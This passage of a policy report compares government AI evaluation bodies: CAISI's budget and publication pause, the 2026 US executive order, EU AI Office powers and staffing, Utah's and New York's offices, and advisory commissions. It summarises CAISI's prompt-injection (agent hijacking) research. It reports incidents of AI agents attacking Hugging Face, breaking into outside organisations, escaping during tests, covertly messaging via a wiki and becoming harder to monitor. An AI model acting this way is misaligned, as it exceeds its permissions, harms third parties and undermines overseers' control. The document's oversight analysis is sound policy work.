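Neither the committee's briefing nor NIST's slides give CAISI's current headcount. The 2027 request would pay for 34 new AI posts. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30, even if CAISI spent nothing on computing, while AISI has more than 100.

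### What CAISI produces, and for whom

CAISI's agreements with developers make it more capable than its budget suggests. They give its staff privileged access to models before and after release, and let them share results in confidence. Developers also exempt CAISI from terms of service that forbid attacks on a model's safeguards. Other agreements cover private test questions and data from organisations such as METR, RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. A small centre can gain a good deal of outside expertise this way, although it still needs people who can judge that expertise.

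CAISI's work on agent hijacking shows what its own staff can do. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or file, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of the user's. CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then built an evolutionary search for attacks, which repeatedly keeps the ones that work best and varies them. A model is more secure if the search needs more effort to find an attack that works.

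Testing with a fixed list of attacks takes less work but tends to make models look safer than they are, because a real attacker will adapt when the first attempt fails. Using attacks that adapt, CAISI found Chinese models much easier to hijack than leading American ones.

Chinese models are also the subject of CAISI's best-known reports. It published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai later that year. CAISI offers American developers confidentiality in return for access to their models. It can test Chinese developers' open-weight models without such an agreement, and it publishes the results. Readers who see only the public reports might therefore conclude that only Chinese models have serious faults.

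Several groups have a use for this work:

- Federal agencies: CAISI chairs a task force on AI and national security, whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the departments of defence and energy. It passes findings on to them.
- Government buyers: under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, CAISI helps to evaluate AI before agencies buy it.
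- Developers: they receive the results of private tests and can repair their safeguards.
- Other testers: CAISI's draft guidelines explain how to run automated tests, analyse the results statistically and monitor a model after release.
- Congress: seven Republican senators asked Commerce to investigate Chinese open models in August 2025, according to MeriTalk, two months before the first DeepSeek report.

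This is better evidence of demand for CAISI's work than of its effect. The senators may not have prompted the DeepSeek report, since the AI Action Plan had already called for such evaluations in July. It is also hard to tell how many agencies or companies chose a different model because of CAISI's findings.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The case for reorganising the government's AI testing was strong by the spring of 2026. IFP describes a hurried response to Anthropic's Mythos, in which the White House put together a task force in days and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Whatever CAISI knew about Mythos, some of the officials who most needed to use the model did not have it. CISA, which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the model's release.

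President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order bars using it to create a licensing requirement.

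The order does not name CAISI, and it mentions NIST only as the channel through which the lead agencies consult the commerce secretary. An earlier draft, from May, left Commerce out of the consultation, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The same draft would have given the government 90 days' access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

This reversed the existing arrangement. In March, CAISI had chaired the group through which the NSA and CISA worked on model testing. From June, those two agencies were in charge, and CAISI's parent was one of several bodies they had to consult. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it had no obvious claim to run a classified process.

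There are good reasons to put the NSA in charge of cyber tests. Its staff know how real attacks work and can use secret intelligence, and because its director now makes the decision, findings reach the decision-maker more directly. But the classified process covers only cyberattacks, so it does not replace CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the order provided no new money and did not make clear who would do the technical work.

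### The dispute over publication

The Wall Street Journal first reported CAISI's publishing pause a week after the order. Officials reportedly meant the pause to last while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources said the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave the instruction to pause. They also said administration officials disagreed about the order, with some thinking it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

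The reported reason was concern that criminals or hostile states could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A public report that ranks models by hacking skill helps an attacker choose which one to use. If test questions become public, developers can also train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test no longer measures the models' abilities. Developers may also show more to testers who will not publish their findings.

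Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted much of this. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with AI systems. But he objected to losing CAISI's published work, which he argued researchers build on and businesses rely on to avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible".

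Budd's compromise seems workable because the danger lies mainly in attack methods and test questions, which CAISI can leave out of a report. Secrecy achieves little for a Chinese model that anyone can download and test. AISI had published its overall results on Mythos in April without explaining how to repeat the attack.

The pause also contradicted the administration's own plans. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. The budget request sent to Congress in April included $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. Two months later, officials reportedly told the centre to stop that work.

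CAISI's publishing did not stop completely. NIST has since released assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, an account of joint work with AISI, and its advice on incidents. On 24 November it opened a draft guide for public comment, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift means how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. Yet in November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The most likely explanation is that the pause applied mainly to tests of American models, while NIST kept publishing methods and reports on Chinese models.

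Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on the models' propaganda and censorship. The committee's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) linked this to the lack of a permanent director. The omission is puzzling because such findings would not help hackers or weapon makers, and the Action Plan had asked for them.

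CAISI's findings may still have influenced the government, since CAISI tested Fable 5's new safeguards before the government lifted its controls. But CAISI's own parent department, Commerce, had imposed those controls on 12 June by requiring a licence to distribute the models under an export control law, according to a letter from Representative Liccardo's office (2026). Capitol Releases reported that members of both parties asked Lutnick which technical evaluations the decision was based on.

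The new testing scheme is even harder to examine. The White House was still keeping its voluntary framework secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what part, if any, CAISI plays in the tests.

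On 19 August, Commerce revised its scientific integrity policy, a less noticed change that may matter to CAISI's scientists. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the department removed a ban on political interference and a commitment to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration. The letter is about census and economic statistics, and there is no sign that officials have used the change against CAISI. But NIST is part of Commerce, so a CAISI tester whose report is suppressed now has one fewer rule to appeal to.

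### Closer to the White House

By November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, since a finding might reach the president sooner but never be made public.

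Intelligence officials have also gained a role. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton can combine test results with secret information about what other countries are building, which CAISI cannot easily do. Some critics quoted in TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* argued that the force was not the answer. The White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press about CAISI, but said that Trump had formally established the force.

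It remains unclear how the force, the NSA's classified process and CAISI will divide the work. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. CAISI would be a natural choice to do so because it already has agreements with several of those companies and staff who can test their models.

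Members of Congress have tried to make the centre more secure. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported $100 million. OpenAI has also called for a stronger CAISI. Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including fellowships for technical specialists. This would ease the shortage of money, but some of the funding could come from the companies that CAISI tests.

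A law would make CAISI harder to close. But like the statutory footing once planned for AISI, it would not by itself require developers to submit models. It also would not guarantee the centre's right to publish, and Congress would still have to approve its funding each year. Obernolte also has little time, because any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

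## AI offices with legal powers: the European Union, Utah and New York

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, and British officials had no power to require a test. The European Commission's AI Office can order a developer to hand over documents or provide access to a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers can get officials access, but officials still have to know what to ask for and understand what they receive.

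### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. All companies that put these models on the market, which the Act calls "providers", must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act says carry "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

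*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that escalate from asking questions to imposing fines, and each step requires different skills.

| Step | What officials can do | Who they need |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and written answers | Someone who notices which test results are missing |
| Structured dialogue | Question the developer about its tests and safeguards | Engineers who can follow up a vague answer |
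| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access up to its source code and weights | Testers, security and biology specialists, people who can run large models |
| Corrective measure (Article 93) | Order a fix, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Engineers who can tell whether a fix works, and people who know who depends on the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Lawyers, and technical staff whose evidence will survive an appeal |

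Even a request for information, seemingly the easiest step, takes technical expertise, because a developer can answer truthfully and still leave out what matters. If a company reports that its model failed a hacking test, an experienced tester will ask how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on, questions that a lawyer working alone might not think to ask.

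Articles 91 to 93 do not let the AI Office summon a company's engineers for an interview. The closest alternative is a structured dialogue, which officials may open before they request access to a model or order a measure. Developers have good reason to take part, because officials who get poor answers can go on to take those steps. If a developer offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The quality of those commitments will depend on the skill of the officials who negotiate them, as it does with the test plan in a sandbox.

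Evaluation is the power that AISI and CAISI most obviously lack. The AI Office can use it when the documents are insufficient or when the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, so it is not a routine check before every launch. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets officials demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host the model. Officials can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which is what Charnock and colleagues wanted for outside assessors. They can also make the developer switch off logging, so that it cannot see their test questions and train its next model on them.

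Few people can make good use of access to a model's weights. Testing through the ordinary interface mostly takes careful questions and enough attempts, while working with the weights takes research-level skill. It might let testers find out whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has only learned to refuse, which AISI often has to infer from behaviour. Officials would also have to guard access to the weights, which are among the most valuable files in the industry.

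The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It has to weigh their ties to developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to the choice. Christoph points out that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Many of them have presumably worked with a developer recently, so the independence check will leave even fewer to choose from.

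If officials find a breach or a serious systemic risk, they can order the developer to address it and, in extreme cases, to take the model off the European market. In an emergency, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings, but only if it has preliminary evidence that the developer broke the Act. Its technical staff would therefore have to find evidence of a specific infringement quickly, whereas the American government gave no explanation for its order on Fable 5.

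The fine comes last and takes longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% of turnover for companies that withhold information or refuse access. But Article 101 sets the ceiling for those offences at 3%, the same as for breaking the rules themselves, as Cornelißen (2026) also reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. With a 1% ceiling, a company hiding a serious fault might pay a smaller fine for refusing the test than for failing it.

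Even a 3% fine may not deter the largest developers. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, note that Google reportedly earned back a €2.4 billion antitrust fine in 14 days. Losing the European market for a few months would probably hurt more, so the power to restrict a model may give companies a stronger reason to cooperate than the fine does.

### How many people do this work

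Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ, but only slightly after accounting for the date and units each figure covers. The most precise come from a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). At the end of July 2026, the office had 145 staff in six units, including 38 in the AI safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit.

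Earlier in the year Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 two days before the official gave the figure of 38. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two units together, one fewer than the official's total. The counts may differ because people join and leave, and some may include advisers or vacant posts. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gives "more than 125" staff, which is probably out of date.

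About 38 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the safety unit's staff in mid-2026. The total of 145 overstates the number of people working on enforcement, because half of them work in units for subjects such as robotics, health and innovation policy. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts (the match with the safety unit's size is a coincidence), subject to the EU's 2027 budget. These posts are for both enforcement units and would bring their combined staff to about 110. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

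The office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers, so it supervises at least that many. The two units have 72 people, or at most 2.4 per provider. The safety unit alone has at most about 1.3 per provider, and with all the proposed posts the two units would have at most 3.7.

The ratio shows that the office cannot examine every provider's models in depth at once, since a single thorough evaluation could occupy much of the safety unit for weeks. But officials can spend more time on the companies that matter most, so the ratio does not show how well the office can watch them. If ten of the providers had models with systemic risk, the safety unit would have nearly four people for each. For this reason, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted by Soares, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models.

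A headcount also doesn't show how much other work the staff have. Since the Omnibus took effect in July 2026, they may have to supervise a company's chatbot as well as the model behind it, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. AISI has no such duties, yet its technical staff is well over twice the size of the whole safety unit.

### The first requests

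The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He writes that the office assumed in its requests that companies had used the previous year to prepare their documents, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

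One set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Another, on security, went to selected developers of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), officials asked how the companies would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' advice. Answers to the last two questions could show whether voluntary testing works. AISI and CAISI know what they told each developer, but an office with legal powers can ask every developer what it did with the advice it received.

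The summer's incidents gave the office a harder case. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said it had received an incident report. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The timing matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. On 11 September Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model.

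Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Officials found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' reporting as summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is the clearest difference so far between the AI Office and the voluntary institutes. AISI can also tell a developer that its answers are inadequate, but it cannot require better ones.

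*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for further information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question suggests that the officials follow the research, because no single incident would have revealed the problem.

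OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this covers agents that escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two inquiries as a test of whether the Act applies to such cases. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but is much less convincing once an agent has broken into another company's computers. It would also be hard to apply to a model already on sale, and Stan reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's flagship. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has no authority over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, however good its staff are.

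By late November the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers urged it to use its other powers, including evaluations and fines. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. They are right about this gap, because officials can make only limited use of answers about computing power or test results that they cannot check, even if a false answer carries a fine.

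### Inside the Commission or outside it

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade deals. Some members of the European Parliament wanted a more independent office with its own staff and funding, but others objected to the cost of an agency, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*.

The argument for independence has grown stronger as the US government has opposed European digital rules more openly. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, an independent analyst, write that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. They add that in early 2026 the Commission's president personally ordered the delay of a fine on Google that officials had already prepared. Those cases arose under other laws, but the Commission would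 also decide whether to fine OpenAI. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be independent but does not require this of the Commission.

Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) explains the problem with a simple game in which enforcing a rule is worth *B* to the EU and a trade war would cost it a larger amount, *D*. Without a threat, the EU enforces and gains *B*. If Washington credibly threatens to retaliate, enforcement leaves the EU with a net loss, *B* − *D*, so a Commission that cares about trade will back down. An agency whose only job is to apply the law would ignore *D* and enforce anyway, which makes the threat less useful. But if Washington still carried out the threat, Europe would suffer the trade war, and the agency would have no responsibility for ending it.

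Research on other regulators gives moderate support for independence. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found that studies of utility and financial regulators report either better results from independent agencies or no significant difference. In antitrust enforcement, the benefit disappeared when agencies were independent in law but not in practice. Bruegel also noted in March 2026 that there was no evidence yet of the Commission wrongly enforcing its digital laws, although a case that officials never open would leave little evidence.

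Despite these arguments, Bruegel recommended an independent agency only for the EU's law on online platforms, and thought one might be unsuitable for the AI Act for now. It doubted that an agency could both improve enforcement of the Act and be legally and technically feasible. One obstacle is a 1958 court ruling, *Meroni*, which bars EU agencies from having discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. A later ruling relaxed this for precisely defined powers, but deciding whether a new model poses a systemic risk takes a lot of judgement, and nobody has defined that risk precisely.

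Officials inside the Commission also stress the advantage of keeping the people who write rules close to those who enforce them. In principle this is a strong argument, because a tester who finds that a rule makes no sense can quickly tell its author. Zenner and Koomen reply that it has not worked that way, since the AI Office and the Commission's platform teams have struggled to coordinate even on deepfakes. Some national governments would also be unlikely to welcome a stronger agency. *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Italy, Germany and others resisted giving the AI Office more powers.

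Zenner and Koomen propose turning the European Health and Digital Executive Agency into an enforcement agency during the EU's next long-term budget, from 2028 to 2034. This would avoid creating a new institution. But executive agencies normally work under the Commission's supervision, so the converted agency might be less independent than its new name implied.

CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) suggests a smaller change, with separate teams inside the Commission for writing laws, enforcing them and evaluating them. CERRE is a think tank whose members include companies that an EU digital regulator would supervise, though its advice to hire engineers and rely less on consultants is unlikely to make that supervision lighter. For the next year or two, separate teams seem the better choice. The safety unit has fewer than 40 people, is in the middle of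 its first cases and could lose staff if it moved to another institution. Political pressure matters most when the Commission decides on a fine or a recall, and the Commission could reduce that pressure without moving anyone by publishing the technical findings before the decision.

### Utah's small office

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is much smaller, with a director and a handful of staff. The state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act created it in 2024 inside the Department of Commerce. Its main legal power is to offer relief from state rules, which is why companies come to it. It cannot demand a model's weights or fine a developer.

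The office uses regulatory mitigation agreements, which last up to 12 months and can be extended once for another 12. An agreement can reduce the fines a company would face or give it time to fix a violation before any penalty applies. In return, the company accepts limits on the product and reports to the office, much as in a sandbox that grants waivers.

The Utah office also runs a learning laboratory, in which its staff choose a topic and study it with companies, academics and other regulators. By law, the office must report its findings and recommend legislation to a committee of the state legislature on a fixed date each year. Legislators can ignore the recommendations, but Norway's data protection authority had no comparable route for its advice on welfare data.

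Mental health was the laboratory's first topic. Utah licenses its therapists, but its licensing law was written for people, and it was unclear whether a chatbot that talked to a user about depression was practising therapy without a licence. A strict answer could have kept useful products out of a state short of therapists, while a lax one would have left users unprotected. The steps from study to law were quick:

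- March 2024: Utah's governor signs the act that creates the office.
- July 2024: the office opens and takes up mental health.
- Late 2024: it makes its first agreement, with ElizaChat, a start-up developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers.
- 25 March 2025: the governor signs House Bill 452 on mental-health chatbots.
- 7 May 2025: the law takes effect, ten months after the office opened.

House Bill 452 requires a mental-health chatbot to make clear that it is not human. Its supplier may not sell users' identifiable health information or what they type, with narrow exceptions, and may not use what they type to target advertising. Each violation can cost up to $2,500. The law also gives suppliers a defence against claims of unlicensed practice if they keep and follow a detailed written policy. The policy must cover, among other things, the involvement of licensed therapists, testing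 and the handling of users at risk of harm.

The defence is probably the part of the law that draws most on the laboratory's work. A legislator could have written the disclosure rule without studying any products, since similar rules for other chatbots already existed, but a workable list of precautions requires some knowledge of how therapists and developers build and check these systems. Like the agreement with ElizaChat, the defence reduces a company's legal risk if it takes specified precautions. Utah turned the terms of an experiment into a general rule within months, which Canada's securities regulators failed to do for years.

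It is harder to say whether the law is better than what Utah would have passed without the office. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, so a ban was a realistic alternative. Whether users in Utah are better off than those in Illinois depends on how good the chatbots are and how many people would otherwise get no help, and there has been little time to find out since the law passed.

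The office's closeness to companies is also a risk. It studied rules for mental-health chatbots while negotiating with a company that wanted to sell one. With so few staff, it depends heavily on participants and outside experts for technical knowledge. It partly makes up for this by working on a few narrow questions at a time. In January 2026, for instance, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI worked alone. A small office can understand the results without training a model or inspecting its weights, because it mainly has to count how often the doctors disagreed with the AI.

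### New York's new regulator

New York is putting frontier AI under an existing regulator, the Department of Financial Services. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office inside the department will oversee these developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

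The department is an unusual place for an AI safety office, but it has some relevant experience. It examines banks and insurers, licenses cryptocurrency businesses and has enforced its own cybersecurity rules since 2017. Its staff should know how to read an incident report and tell when a company's practice differs from its written policy. The department also recovers most of its costs from the companies it supervises. Charging AI developers in a similar way would protect the new office from the shortage of money that has limited CAISI.

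Its examiners have much less experience judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether a developer's tests would detect it. The RAISE Act relies mainly on documents and incident reports, so New York can start without a testing laboratory. But the office will need at least a few people who can read a safety framework as a developer's own engineers would. Without them, it could punish a company for reporting an incident late but would struggle to challenge a weak framework.

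## Advisory commissions and scientific panels

A government that cannot hire enough technical staff can appoint a commission of outside experts to study a question and give written advice. This is cheap, and it brings in professors and engineers who would never apply for a civil service job. But the experts leave when the work ends, and how much of their knowledge the government retains depends on how it set up the commission.

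### From appointment to delivery

Most expert bodies follow roughly the same steps. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, is typical. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the group receives a request or picks a subject itself, and its secretariat defines what the advice should cover. A support team gathers evidence, and the members then draft their recommendations, take comments and deliver the result.

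Whoever chooses a panel's members greatly influences its conclusions. Questions about AI usually require expertise from several disciplines. On Utah's question about mental-health chatbots, an engineer could estimate how often a chatbot fails to notice that a user is suicidal, a psychiatrist would know what such a failure can lead to, and a lawyer could say who would be liable. None of them could write a good rule alone. Mixed groups tend to be slower, because the members first have to learn what the others mean by words such as "risk".

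Commission members mostly have other jobs, so the secretariat often chooses the witnesses and writes the first draft. For an official who wants to steer a commission discreetly, running the secretariat is therefore more effective than being a member. Commissions usually draw their evidence from published research, hearings and written comments. Few can test a model themselves, so on frontier models they depend on what developers publish and what bodies like AISI find.

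A commission that wants every member to sign its report will look for wording that nobody objects to, so the minister who reads it may never learn that the experts were split, which could be the most useful thing they had to report. Commissions can avoid this by voting, attaching a minority opinion or setting out several options. Finally, advice is easier to ignore if nobody has to respond to it by a fixed date.

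### Where the knowledge goes

A temporary commission dissolves after it reports. Its members can be blunt because they aren't seeking reappointment, but no one remains to explain or update the report. Some commissions therefore propose a permanent successor. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI finished its work in 2024 by proposing a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the UN has since set up both.

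A standing panel can revisit a subject as the subject changes. But its members work elsewhere, so the government keeps little in-house expertise beyond the secretariat, and it loses some of what the panel has learned whenever a member's term ends.

A staffed advisory agency retains the most expertise, because its employees know the files, the methods and whom to contact. It is also the most expensive design, and a legislature that abolishes it keeps little more than its documents.

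### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that legislators would not have to rely on the White House and lobbyists for technical advice. By the 1990s OTA had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, approved its major studies.

For each study, staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled an outside panel of specialists and interested parties, such as companies and unions. The panel criticised the plan and the drafts, but its members did not have to agree with the result, and the staff remained responsible for the text. OTA also did not need to force a consensus, because it gave Congress several policy options with the likely consequences of each instead of one recommendation.

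Some of OTA's roughly 750 reports had visible effects. In 1983 its staff found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them for that purpose. But OTA's larger studies often took well over a year. Members of Congress complained about the delays, and that pace would be far too slow for a decision about a new frontier model.

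The Republicans who won control of Congress in November 1994 wanted to start their spending cuts with Congress itself, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in September 1995. Its closure showed that competent work and a bipartisan board are not enough to protect an advisory body. OTA had many satisfied users, but because it avoided taking sides, few of them had a strong reason to fight for it.

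After the Office of Technology Assessment closed, libraries kept its reports, but no staff remained to update them or answer further questions from senators. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it, but it would have to recruit the staff from scratch.

It is harder to show that Congress passed worse laws as a result. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, took on some of OTA's work. GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That year, after a study requested by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening those two agencies rather than reviving OTA.

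### Industry's weight in a European expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Companies and trade associations held roughly half of the seats, and a former president of Nokia chaired the group.

Thomas Metzinger, one of the few philosophers on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, helped draft a list of "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and scoring citizens. In April 2019 he wrote in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that other members had insisted on dropping the term, and he called the result "ethics washing". The published guidelines describe such uses as "critical concerns". They also include a note that members support the overall framework but do not necessarily agree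 with every statement. The note does not identify which members disagreed, if any, or with which statements.

The industry members may have had good reasons, since people who build AI often know which bans would be unworkable. They also did not need a majority, because any large bloc in a group that seeks consensus can in effect veto strong wording. The balance of seats therefore matters well before industry holds half of them.

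The damage seems to have been limited. Two months later, the same group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act now prohibits social scoring. The Act's preamble also repeats the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include human oversight and transparency.

### A commission that wrote its own bills

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It held its early meetings in private, until the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued and a federal court ruled in 2020 that the commission was subject to the law requiring advisory committees to hold open meetings.

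The commission's staff turned many of the recommendations into draft legislation. This made them easier to enact, because a congressional aide could put the text straight into the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. It also meant that a group including several technology executives was supplying the wording of laws that could affect their companies.

How much of this Congress enacted depends on the count, and there seems to be no agreed one. Six of the more prominent proposals give some idea:

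- A Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology: enacted, although the law only says that the defence secretary "may" set one up.
- A national store of computing power and data for AI researchers: Congress created a task force to plan it.
- Large subsidies for making chips in the United States: enacted in 2022.
- A technology council in the White House, led by the vice president: not enacted.
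- An academy to train digital specialists for government: not enacted.
- Civilian AI research funding of $32 billion a year by 2026: not enacted.

That is three out of six on a generous count, but only one on a strict count, because the steering committee was optional and the task force only made a plan. Even the chip subsidies are a doubtful success for the commission, because they had powerful supporters outside it and Congress authorised the programme two months before the commission's final report of March 2021.

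The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation led by the commission's former executive director. The project kept much of the commission's knowledge together, but outside government and with funding from a technology investor.

### California's report and SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. They published a draft report in March 2025, took comments and issued the final version in June. They did not endorse any bill, but three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which covers largely the same subjects as the report.

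| What the experts advised | What SB 53 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose safety practices, security, tests and how they acquire training data | Large developers publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers publish a report with each new model; nothing on training data, which another California law partly covers | Most of it |
| Independent evaluation, with legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no compulsory audit and no protection for researchers | Little |
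| Protection for whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | Protects employees who work on the gravest risks; contractors are left out | Part |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public can report too | Close |
| Thresholds that do not rest on computing power alone and are easy to update | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers that have over $500 million in revenue; a state department suggests updates each year | Part |

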